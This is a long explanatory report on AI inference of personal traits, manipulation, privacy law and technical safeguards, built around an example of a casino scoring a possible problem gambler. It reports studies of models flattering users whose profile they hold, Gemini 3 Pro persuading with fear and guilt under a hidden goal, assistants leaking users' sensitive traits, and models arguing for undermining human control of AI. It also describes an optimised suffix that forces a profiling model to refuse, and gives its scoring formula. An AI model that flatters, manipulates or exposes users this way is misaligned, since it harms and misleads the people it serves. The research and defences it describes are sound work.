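All 14 models agreed with the user more when they had the user's profile. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Nobody instructed the models to please the user, so this was a side effect of having information about the user. The last two rows suggest that neither the extra text nor the mere presence of a profile was the cause.

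If the woman in the survey example told a chatbot that she could stop gambling whenever she liked, such a side effect could make the chatbot more likely to agree with her. This probably wouldn't count as manipulation under any theory that requires an intention to influence her, but it could leave her with the same false belief.

The experiment measured what the models wrote, not how people reacted to it. The researchers also designed each message to get a model to agree with that particular person, so the increases may not apply to ordinary conversations. They gave the models accurate profiles, whereas an inferred profile could contain mistakes. Those mistakes would probably make the increases smaller, since using someone else's profile had little effect.

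### Manipulation without inferred traits

A casino that chooses its targets well still needs a message that works on them. The nine Google DeepMind studies that King describes tested how well an AI system can influence people when it has no profile of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives the full account, with results for 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

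Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as stirring up fear or guilt. For another, they didn't tell it to use these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

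The table shows how much the manipulative version increased the odds that people who started on the opposite side would switch. The last column converts these figures into percentages, assuming that 20% of the people who read the cards switched.

| Topic | Odds ratio | Share who would switch |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.44 | 46% |
| Public policy | 2.10 | 34% |
| Dietary supplements | 1.42 | 26% |

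These results don't show that manipulative tactics caused the switching. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a tactic when the researchers had asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. But the two versions of the model didn't differ significantly in how many people switched sides on policies or investments. The manipulative version did better only on supplements. Ordinary persuasion, or just having a conversation, might explain much of the model's advantage over the cards.

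In policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, though, and the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

None of the studies tested the use of inferred traits. The model may have picked up cues during the conversations, which lasted at least five exchanges, but the researchers didn't compare versions with and without the use of those cues. They leave personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people to future work. The investments and supplements were invented, and participants had only small bonuses at stake. King cautions that the results don't necessarily predict how people behave outside the lab.

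The studies found differences between countries that a manipulator could use to choose targets. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit money or agree to take action, but the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often. A manipulator who wanted sales would therefore choose different targets from one who wanted to change opinions.

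## What do existing laws cover, and what do they leave out?

European law gives people rights over the data they provide, and it gives the person being profiled rights once someone makes a guess about her. But almost nobody has rights over the trained model that a company uses to make the guess. The US has no general federal privacy law, so protection there depends mostly on the state.

### Collecting the contributors' data

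The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The organisers of the gambling survey would need a legal ground, such as consent, to record who answered what. Gambling disorder is a recognised illness, so they would probably need explicit consent, which the GDPR usually requires for "special categories" of data such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Contributors could ask for a copy of their answers, withdraw their consent or demand deletion.

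The woman in the survey example has no rights at this stage, because the survey contains no data about her. If the organisers broke the rules, only the contributors would have a claim, and she probably wouldn't hear about it.

The GDPR also requires organisations to state a purpose when they collect data and to keep to it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) calls this limit "rather toothless" in practice. A company may reuse data for any purpose compatible with the original one, and the company itself judges what is compatible. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz) points out that companies rarely collect data to train models, but often decide later to use it for prediction or personalised advertising.

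The EU may soon loosen these rules. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR, but its GDPR changes are not yet law. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), national governments agreed their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament should agree its own in February. The governments' text would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could still object.

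*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that the text would presume such an interest for almost any use connected with AI, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who were never customers. The right to object may not help much either. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it "largely theoretical" after training, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a model. The dispute matters less for the woman in the survey example, because contributors' objections would barely change the guess about her.

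### Holding the trained model

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The survey table contains four counts and no names, so its organisers could sell it to a casino without anyone's consent.

It can be hard to tell whether a trained model counts as anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant. A language model that repeats people's email addresses could fail this test.

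Differential privacy makes the test easier to pass, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier treat a model trained with it as anonymous even when the training data were not. Differential privacy can therefore help put a model outside the GDPR even though people can still use the model to guess that the woman gambles.

Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. In one case, an EU agency that deals with failing banks gave coded data to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no reasonable means of reversing the code. The law firm Legance (2026) explains that the same dataset could therefore be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The Commission wanted to write this idea into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Privacy regulators objected that this would narrow the definition, and EU governments' negotiating position keeps the existing one (White, *EU member states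 finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give an example of the harm this gap could cause. Psychiatric patients let a university hospital use anonymised recordings of their voices to train a model that detects depression. The hospital may then sell the model to an insurer, which can run it on people who call its hotline. Or it may share the recordings and medical records so that the insurer can train its own. The patients agreed to neither, but the GDPR no longer gives them a say. The callers get rights only when the insurer analyses their voices, and by then they may have to consent to get insurance at all.

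Parts of this scenario have already happened. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that UK Biobank, a large medical research database, shared anonymised data with insurers. According to heise online's *AI models*, one company markets software to employers for recognising depressed job applicants by their voices.

### Limiting what a model may be used for

To close the gap, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules that would apply even to anonymous data:

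- A company may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data.
- A company may train a model on a dataset only if it can prove what those purposes were and keeps to them.

They would also require developers to register a model with a public authority if others could reuse it in high-risk ways. The authority could then act before anyone applied the model to a person, which is useful because patients and callers cannot track a model from one owner to the next.

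The rules would stop the insurer, but they would do little about the gambling survey if a casino ran it and told contributors that it was for marketing. A purpose limit holds a company to its stated purpose without judging whether that purpose is acceptable. The second rule is also hard to apply to general-purpose language models. People who posted complaints about Melbourne's traffic weren't doing so to train a model, so a strict version of the rule would ban most language models, while a loose one would allow them almost any use.

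### Making a guess about the target

The woman gets rights when the casino applies the pattern to her. Custers (2018) explains in *Profiling as inferred data. Amplifier effects and positive feedback loops* that inferred data about a group may not be personal data, but become personal data when a company ascribes them to an identifiable person. For example, the statistic that 30% of people with a certain browsing pattern have a gambling problem isn't about any particular person, but it becomes data about her when the casino records "30%" beside her name or cookie.

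Whether that note also counts as sensitive data depends on how courts treat inferences. The leading case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded organisation refused to file a declaration of private interests. The state would have published much of the declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could use it to infer the person's sexual orientation.

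In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing data from which someone's sensitive traits can be inferred counts as processing sensitive data. The GDPR restricts data "revealing" someone's politics or religion but data "concerning" their health or sex life, and "concerning" could be read to cover only direct statements. The Court rejected that reading because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others and undermine the rule's purpose.

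A partner's name is much stronger evidence than a browsing pattern, but two later rulings suggest that weaker inferences count too. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), about Facebook's tracking of visits to other websites, the Court held that it doesn't matter whether the sensitive information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

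By this reasoning, a prediction that someone has a 30% chance of a gambling disorder may well be health data, though none of the three rulings sets a minimum probability. The Court will probably need to set one eventually, because if any correlation were enough, a man's Facebook like for Britney Spears would count as sensitive data about his sexual orientation.

The woman has considerable protection on paper. The casino would probably need her explicit consent to make the guess. It would normally have to tell her that it holds data about her, show her the data on request, and stop profiling her for direct marketing if she objected. The Court ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that if a lender relies heavily on an automated score, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply even to the separate company that calculated the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it added that people can demand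 an explanation they can understand of how such a system used their data.

Some of these rights work better for facts than for guesses. To have a record corrected, a person must show that it is wrong. Custers considers this impossible for inferred data without access to the analysis tools and other people's data. A probability is even harder to dispute. If the woman has never placed a bet, the casino can reply that it estimated only a 30% chance of a gambling problem, and that most people with her browsing pattern don't have one. The right to take one's data to another company doesn't cover inferences. Custers notes that a company can exploit this by keeping its inferences and deleting the data behind them.

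### Finding out about a breach

People can use their right of access only if they know whom to ask. Uber drivers knew which company to ask, and they used access requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*). RTM also knew, because he was a customer of the gambling firm he sued. But the woman in the survey example may never have heard of the casino that has scored her.

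A recent Norwegian case shows how much it can take to expose a company that people don't deal with directly. Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, processed data from the gay dating app Grindr. The privacy group noyb complained in 2020, after an investigation by the Norwegian Consumer Council, a public body (noyb, *Privacy win*, 2026). In October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr about €8.5 million, citing the GDPR's rules on lawful processing and sensitive data (European Data Protection Board, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, 2026). Xandr had deleted records during the investigation (Rijo, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, 2026). The case took two organisations and six years, even though the sensitive fact was evident from the app itself. A company that guessed such a fact from ordinary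 browsing would leave less evidence for outsiders to find.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose making companies justify an inference before they use it. Their right would apply to "high risk inferences", meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify. A company would have to explain three things:

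1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. The woman wouldn't have to prove that she doesn't gamble, as she would under the right to correct a record. She could accept the 30% figure and still object to how the casino used it. A clinic might pass the same test, despite the casino failing it, if the clinic used the figure to offer her treatment.

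The proposal therefore covers something that purpose limits leave out, but "acceptable" is a vague standard. Casinos, regulators and gamblers would disagree about what it means, and courts would have to decide case by case. A dishonest company could also avoid the procedure by never admitting that it had made an inference.

### Rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. It also forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35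 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The casino chatbot's late-night bonus offer to the woman in the survey example is truthful, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities seems to fit better than the other ban. A gambling disorder might count as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation, but loneliness or a recent break-up probably wouldn't count as either.

The casino could also argue that losing €20 on one bet isn't significant harm, although the Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time. Someone would then have to show that the chatbot distorted her behaviour, even though she might have gambled that night anyway.

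The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies even if the company didn't intend the effect, so it could cover a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned from feedback to encourage susceptible users. Older EU consumer law sets a lower bar for harm. It forbids aggressive sales practices that lead people to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, even if the harm is small.

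Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a few kinds of inference. Companies may not use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from such data, except for medical or safety reasons. The first ban doesn't cover health, and neither ban covers guesses from ordinary text or browsing.

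The Omnibus's amendments to the AI Act are already in force, unlike its changes to the GDPR. They keep the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and ban apps that make fake nude images of people. But they delay the duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include AI that scores people's credit or prices their life and health insurance.

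Anyone can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to a national authority, but the Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation.

### Rules on targeted advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act also limits who may receive an advertisement, whatever it contains. It forbids online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people using special categories of personal data, which include health data, and from showing children advertisements based on profiling. If a gambling disorder counts as health data, a social network may not let a casino target advertisements at people the network has profiled as having one.

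The casino can get around this by using its own website or chatbot, which usually isn't an "online platform" under the Act. It can also ask the social network to find people who are likely to click, a group that may include many problem gamblers. It is unsettled whether this counts as using health data.

Users have some chance of noticing, because platforms must show people the main reasons they are seeing an ad, and the largest platforms must keep public ad archives. But "people interested in games" could accurately describe the casino's audience without revealing why the system selected her.

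The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter. A campaign may use personal data to target online advertisements only if the person provided the data and gave separate, explicit consent to that use. It may not use special categories of data to profile people, even with their consent. These rules would rule out targeting people whose politics a model had inferred from their shopping. They protect people who never consented to anything, because a campaign needs consent from each person it targets, not just from those whose data trained the model.

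### The United States

California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or "psychological trends". In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can demand to see such inferences even if the business made them itself from public data, though the business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. A Californian could ask the casino for its 30% estimate, but she would again have to know that the casino had one.

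Her right to delete is weaker, because it covers only information that a business collected from her. A separate law, the Delete Act, lets residents make a single deletion request that goes to all registered data brokers. This helps people who don't know which brokers hold their data. The request wouldn't cover the survey table, because California's law also excludes anonymous statistics.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. It would apply to a shop that worked out from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant. A company generally needs a person's consent to collect or share such data, unless it needs the data to provide a service the person asked for. People can sue companies that violate the act. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

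The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also acted against companies that sell inferences. In 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of using people's phone locations to infer their medical decisions, political activities and religious views, and of selling that information. The company agreed to restrictions on its use of sensitive location data.

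In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition, delete their photos and the models it had built from them. Deleting the models goes further than deleting one contributor's record, because it removes the ability to make the guess. But the FTC ordered this because Everalbum had misled its contributors. If all the contributors to the gambling survey had given proper consent, that reason would not apply, and the woman herself can't ask for the model to be deleted.

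### When data pass to another owner

The purposes data is used for can also change when a company fails. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the sale will include user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

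Such conversations could be used to infer traits of the users, some of whom may have told a companion things they would tell nobody else. They could also be used to train a model to guess loneliness or depression in people who never used the service. Nothing suggests that the buyer plans to do either.

American law offers limited protection against a transfer like this. Bankruptcy law adds safeguards mainly when the sale would break the company's privacy policy. Californians can opt out of the sale of their data, but not when the data change hands in a bankruptcy or merger. The new owner must, however, notify them before using the data in a materially different way.

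Users could at least have learned of the sale, because bankruptcies are public. The friends and relatives they may have discussed at length would get no notice, and neither would anyone later targeted with a model trained on those conversations.

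## Which safeguards work, and how well?

The woman in the survey example may never learn that a casino has scored her, so legal rights she must exercise herself do little to protect her. Technical safeguards can work even if she never finds out. Software can remove cues to her traits from what she writes, an assistant can avoid revealing those traits, a model can refuse to profile or persuade her, and a developer can hold back a model that is dangerously good at profiling or persuasion.

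### Rewriting text until a model can't guess

Deleting names and addresses barely helps, because a model can infer traits from the rest of the text. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) tested how well a strong model could guess traits such as age and income from 723 synthetic online comments. The model got 62% right with the original comments and 61% after Microsoft's tool for removing personal details had edited them.

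Adversarial anonymisation, which Staab and colleagues proposed as a defence against the inferences they had demonstrated, works better. It repeats three steps:

1. A model plays the attacker, guessing the writer's traits and explaining which details gave them away.
2. A model rewrites the text to remove or blur those details.
3. A model checks that the new text is readable and still means the same thing.

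The process stops when the attacker has no guesses left or after a fixed number of rounds. In the invented message about a night shift, the attacker might guess Britain from "ring the council about the bins", and the rewriter might change the phrase to "make a phone call".

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared several rewriters, including GRASP, a small model they trained to play all three roles. They used the 723 comments and 500 harder texts in which the context reveals the traits. An AI judge scored how much of the meaning the rewrites preserved.

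| Rewriter | Comments: traits guessed | Comments: meaning kept | Harder texts: traits guessed | Harder texts: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Microsoft's tool | 61% | 94% | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 76% | 45% | 68% |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 61% | 38% | 48% |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 42% | 33% | 36% |

Rewriting makes it harder to infer traits, but it also removes a lot of meaning. A question that has lost more than half of its content is of little use to someone who wants advice about night shifts.

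The protection also varies by trait. On the harder texts, GRASP's most private setting cut the share of correct guesses from 89% to 21% for location, but only from 91% to 53% for age and from 52% to 46% for income. For gender, the share fell from 100% to 50%, which is about chance. No rewriter can keep an attacker's accuracy below the base rate for long, since the attacker can always ignore the text and guess the most common answer.

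GRASP's main practical advantage is that it runs on the user's own computer. A person who uses a commercial chatbot as the rewriter has to send it the text she wants to protect. But Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained and tested GRASP on only eight traits, which don't include health or political views.

### Keeping what the writer meant to say

People often reveal traits on purpose. The night-shift message makes sense only if the writer mentions working nights, but the writer could leave out the bins. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a rewriter around this distinction in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. The rewriter infers the writer's purpose, lists the cues that point to each trait, and limits how much the text may reveal about that trait. It then removes or blurs cues that don't serve the writer's purpose.

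They compared it with ordinary adversarial anonymisation, using the same language model for both:

| | Original text | Ordinary method | Intent-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset: traits guessed | 65% | 37% | 35% |
| First dataset: meaning kept | 100% | 83% | 96% |
| Second dataset: traits guessed | 61% | 33% | 41% |
| Second dataset: meaning kept | 100% | 85% | 98% |

The intent-based method keeps far more of the meaning than the older method, but it doesn't reliably protect people better. On the second dataset, it left more traits exposed.

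It also assumes that a text has one kind of reader. The nurse wants other nurses to know that she works nights, but an insurer that reads the same post learns it too. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee against a worst-case attacker, and that future models may use different cues.

### Making the attacker's model refuse

A writer could also try to stop the attacker's model from answering. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) add a short string of text to the end of a post so that a model asked to profile the writer will reply "I cannot" or "I apologize".

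A program finds this suffix by trial and error. It swaps random pieces of the suffix for others and keeps the version with the highest score, where

score = log P(first word is "I") + β log P(next word is "cannot" or "apologize", given "I")

and β sets how much the second word matters. The program first works on getting the model to start with "I", then on getting it to refuse.

Yan and colleagues combined the suffix with their own rewriting method, which targets the words a model attends to most when it guesses. On four small open models, the combination cut the share of correct guesses from 41–57% to below 5%. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would still be right 13% to 16% of the time.

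These results look much better than those for rewriting alone, but they depend on which model the attacker uses. The program needs the probabilities that the model gives to each word, so Yan and colleagues couldn't build suffixes for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against GPT-4o, their rewriting alone cut correct guesses on one dataset from 71% to 27%. Ordinary adversarial anonymisation, with GPT-4o also doing the rewriting, did just as well on that dataset (26%) but worse on a second (42%, against 34% for their method).

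A suffix built for several models also worked on two others, but all of them were small Llama models. An attacker could also delete the suffix before asking for a guess, which would leave only the protection from rewriting.

### When a wrong guess looks like privacy

One model, Qwen 2.5, kept guessing despite the suffix, so Yan and colleagues built a second suffix that pushed it towards a specific wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 58% to 10%, although a wrong guess doesn't prove that the information has gone.

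In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) took medical case descriptions and swapped the words that revealed a patient's sex for their opposites, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". The swap misled a model about the sex of 74% of the patients, so a common way of scoring privacy rated the swapped text as more private than text with the same words blanked out. When they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%.

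They could have spotted the problem from the AUC, the measure that Kosinski and colleagues used for Facebook Likes. The model's AUC on the swapped text was 18%, far below the 50% of random guessing, so reversing every guess would have given 82%. Blanking out the words gave an AUC of 74%.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had the same problem when training GRASP. When they rewarded it only for making the attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise cues without removing them, and a stronger model could still use them. On the harder texts, that model guessed 43% of the traits correctly, compared with 38% when the training penalised every confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong.

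Scores can also change with the model used as the attacker. When Duong and colleagues switched models, the result changed in 124 of 504 comparisons between edited texts, mostly because a difference gained or lost statistical significance. Someone who rewrites a post today can test it only against current models, but the post may stay online for years.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), which also makes only cautious claims about future models, tested whether AI agents could identify people from 53 interview transcripts. The agents named 26 to 40 people after a standard tool had removed personal details, but no more than 7 after the study's best rewriting. In one version of that rewriting, 75% of the facts about the interviewees' backgrounds could still be recovered. This is a success by the study's standards, because researchers need those facts, but it means a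 text can hide someone's identity while still revealing their traits.

Rewriting is the technical safeguard that a target can most easily use herself, and it is evidence against the claim that she can't block the inference. It also fixes much of the problem that Wang and Feamster found, since a model is better than most people at noticing which details are revealing. But it doesn't help the woman in the survey example, whose trait is inferred from her browsing, and it doesn't cover what a target's friends write about her or what she posted before she knew of the risk.

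### Assistants that give their users away

An AI assistant that writes on someone's behalf can create new cues about that person. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv* with ten invented users. Each had a memory file of 27 ordinary facts, and the researchers added three records pointing to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. Five AI models then answered routine messages for the user about things like hotel bookings and group dinners.

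Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private traits. For a user with diabetes, for example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The reader can infer diabetes from these requests even if the assistant never mentions it.

Huang and colleagues counted only cases where the assistant could do its job without using the sensitive records. They also ran every task without those records and subtracted how often the reader still guessed the trait. This separates what the assistant leaked from lucky guesses and base rates.

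Each model was tested with and without an instruction not to overshare sensitive information. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of five replies stated the trait or let the reader guess it.

| Model | Stated, no instruction | Guessed, no instruction | Stated, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
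| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The instruction clearly helped every model and reduced the share of tasks completed properly by at most about 2 percentage points. But it worked much better on what the assistants stated than on what they implied. A reader allowed only one guess would still have been right in 13% to 21% of cases for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

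Neither raising the reasoning effort nor deleting the name of the condition from the user's records made much difference. With the privacy instruction in place, a reader with one guess could identify the trait from GPT-6.1 Sol's output in 25% of cases at low reasoning effort, 21% at medium and 24% at high. Deleting the name left the rate at 21%, because a list of insulin supplies is as revealing as the word "diabetes".

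Some of the gap between stating and implying comes from how the researchers counted. A reply counted as stating a trait only if it contained a word from a fixed list, so asking for a certified kosher meal didn't count as stating that the user was Jewish. The rates also take the worst of five replies, so the rates for a single reply would usually be lower. And the model that read the replies was told to look for private traits. Most hotel clerks don't do that, but a company could easily run such a model on all its incoming messages.

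Huang and colleagues suggest three better safeguards:

- giving the assistant only the memories that a task requires
- having a second model rewrite the reply before it goes out
- asking the user to approve anything revealing

The paper didn't test any of these safeguards. The first seems the most promising, because an assistant can't hint at something it hasn't read. But it wouldn't help people whose needs reveal something about them, such as a user who has to tell somebody that they can't eat the hotel's normal breakfast.

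### Do models refuse to profile people?

There is little sign that models refuse to infer people's traits. If they did, the first claim in the argument would fail in practice for anyone who had to rely on them. Yan and colleagues note that requests to profile a writer look harmless and don't trigger the refusals that a question about bombs would. With no defence in place, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 70% of the traits right. In Huang and colleagues' study, the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna made guesses even though its instructions called it "an adversarial inference agent".

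A general refusal would also be hard to design, because a doctor's AI assistant that notices signs of depression is making the same kind of inference as an insurer's. The casino could get around both a refusal and a consent rule by asking only who is likely to click on its offers.

### Do models refuse to persuade?

Developers have made more progress on getting models to refuse to persuade, at least for some topics. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. FAR.AI, the safety research organisation behind the test, explains in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that the model being tested talks to a simulated user, and a second model judges whether the first tried to persuade the user. The test doesn't measure whether these attempts succeed.

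*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade the user on clearly harmful topics, such as committing violence. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always tried, compared with 35% of the time for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plainer prompt lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%.

Developers can train a model to refuse, but a new version can refuse less often. Refusal can also depend on settings with no obvious connection to safety. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time with low reasoning effort and about 25% with high effort. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

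Google's own tests also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but they didn't find it significantly more effective. Kowal and colleagues think it probably was more effective, because the odds of changing people's beliefs roughly doubled on average. The margins of error were very wide, so this is only weak evidence.

Refusals cover a narrow range of topics. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI. A casino's bonus offer is legal and ordinary, so training a model to refuse extremist recruitment would not make it refuse to write one. The test also doesn't check whether a model will exploit a weakness it has inferred, so it provides little evidence about whether inferred traits make influence stronger.

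Another limit of refusals is that they mainly protect people from users who depend on a company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, or keep using an old version after the developer has released a safer one. In a course project, Begmuratov ran the same test on four open-weight models with 100 conspiracy theories, and they tried to persuade the user 85% to 100% of the time. The best closed models complied about as often on similar topics, so this doesn't show that open models are much worse.

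### What developers measure before release

Several AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the "critical capability level" if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google would then have to review its safeguards before releasing the model to the public. Google told Axios that it tests for this partly with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

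Unlike safeguards that hide personal data, this threshold applies no matter how a model persuades people, so it could catch a model that knows nothing about the people it persuades.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a high critical level for manipulation. A model that helped casinos take more money from problem gamblers would probably not reach it. The framework adds lower warning levels for some other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not for manipulation. It also lets Google consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That is reasonable for one company assessing one release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them.

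In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its tests for severe risks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

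OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's AI law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It describes three levels of ability in detail for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring models after release works better for this risk than testing them beforehand.

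This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on what its organisers do with a model as well as on what the model can do. But a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, and if it is looking for coordinated campaigns, it could easily miss a casino's ordinary sales chats. OpenAI's definition focuses on elections and public opinion. Its example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A scheme that cost 100,000 gamblers $5,000 each might not count as a single incident, and its losses would total only half that sum.

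Neither company's framework lists trait inference as a danger it covers. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and still release a model that is far better at guessing people's illnesses, without having measured the improvement.

### Auditing inference before release

Developers could test for trait inference as they test for other abilities. The closest existing tool, which lets people check what a model associates with their name, works on models that are already public. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report further results from this tool in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*. Participants judged that 87% of the model's answers did not violate their privacy, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase the model's output about them.

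The work also shows why such audits are difficult. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the origin of a correct answer is unclear, so an audit can't show whether deleting a person's record would stop the guess. Audits that rely on volunteers can also miss the most sensitive traits. People in an initial survey worried most about their phone numbers and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users chose to check either.

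An audit before release could avoid some of these problems by using texts from paid volunteers who have reported their own traits. Auditors would need to compare the model's accuracy with that of base-rate guessing. They could also repeat the test with the cues removed, much as Huang and colleagues did with their sensitive records, to see how much of the model's accuracy came from those cues. Running the same test on each new version would provide the missing evidence on how fast the ability grows.

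An audit can measure a model's ability to infer traits but doesn't remove it. As Yan and colleagues point out, developers can't weaken a model's reasoning enough to prevent inference without making it less useful for everything else. An audit would help mainly by giving regulators and customers a reason to demand restrictions, such as limits on profiling thousands of people at a time. It wouldn't protect anyone from a simple statistical model like the one in the survey example, which no AI company would audit.

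### Keeping guesses out of persuasion

Another option is to accept that companies will infer people's traits but stop persuasive systems from using those inferences. This addresses the concern that inferred traits make influence stronger. A casino could still use the 30% estimate to stop sending the woman bonuses, but its sales chatbot would have no access to it.

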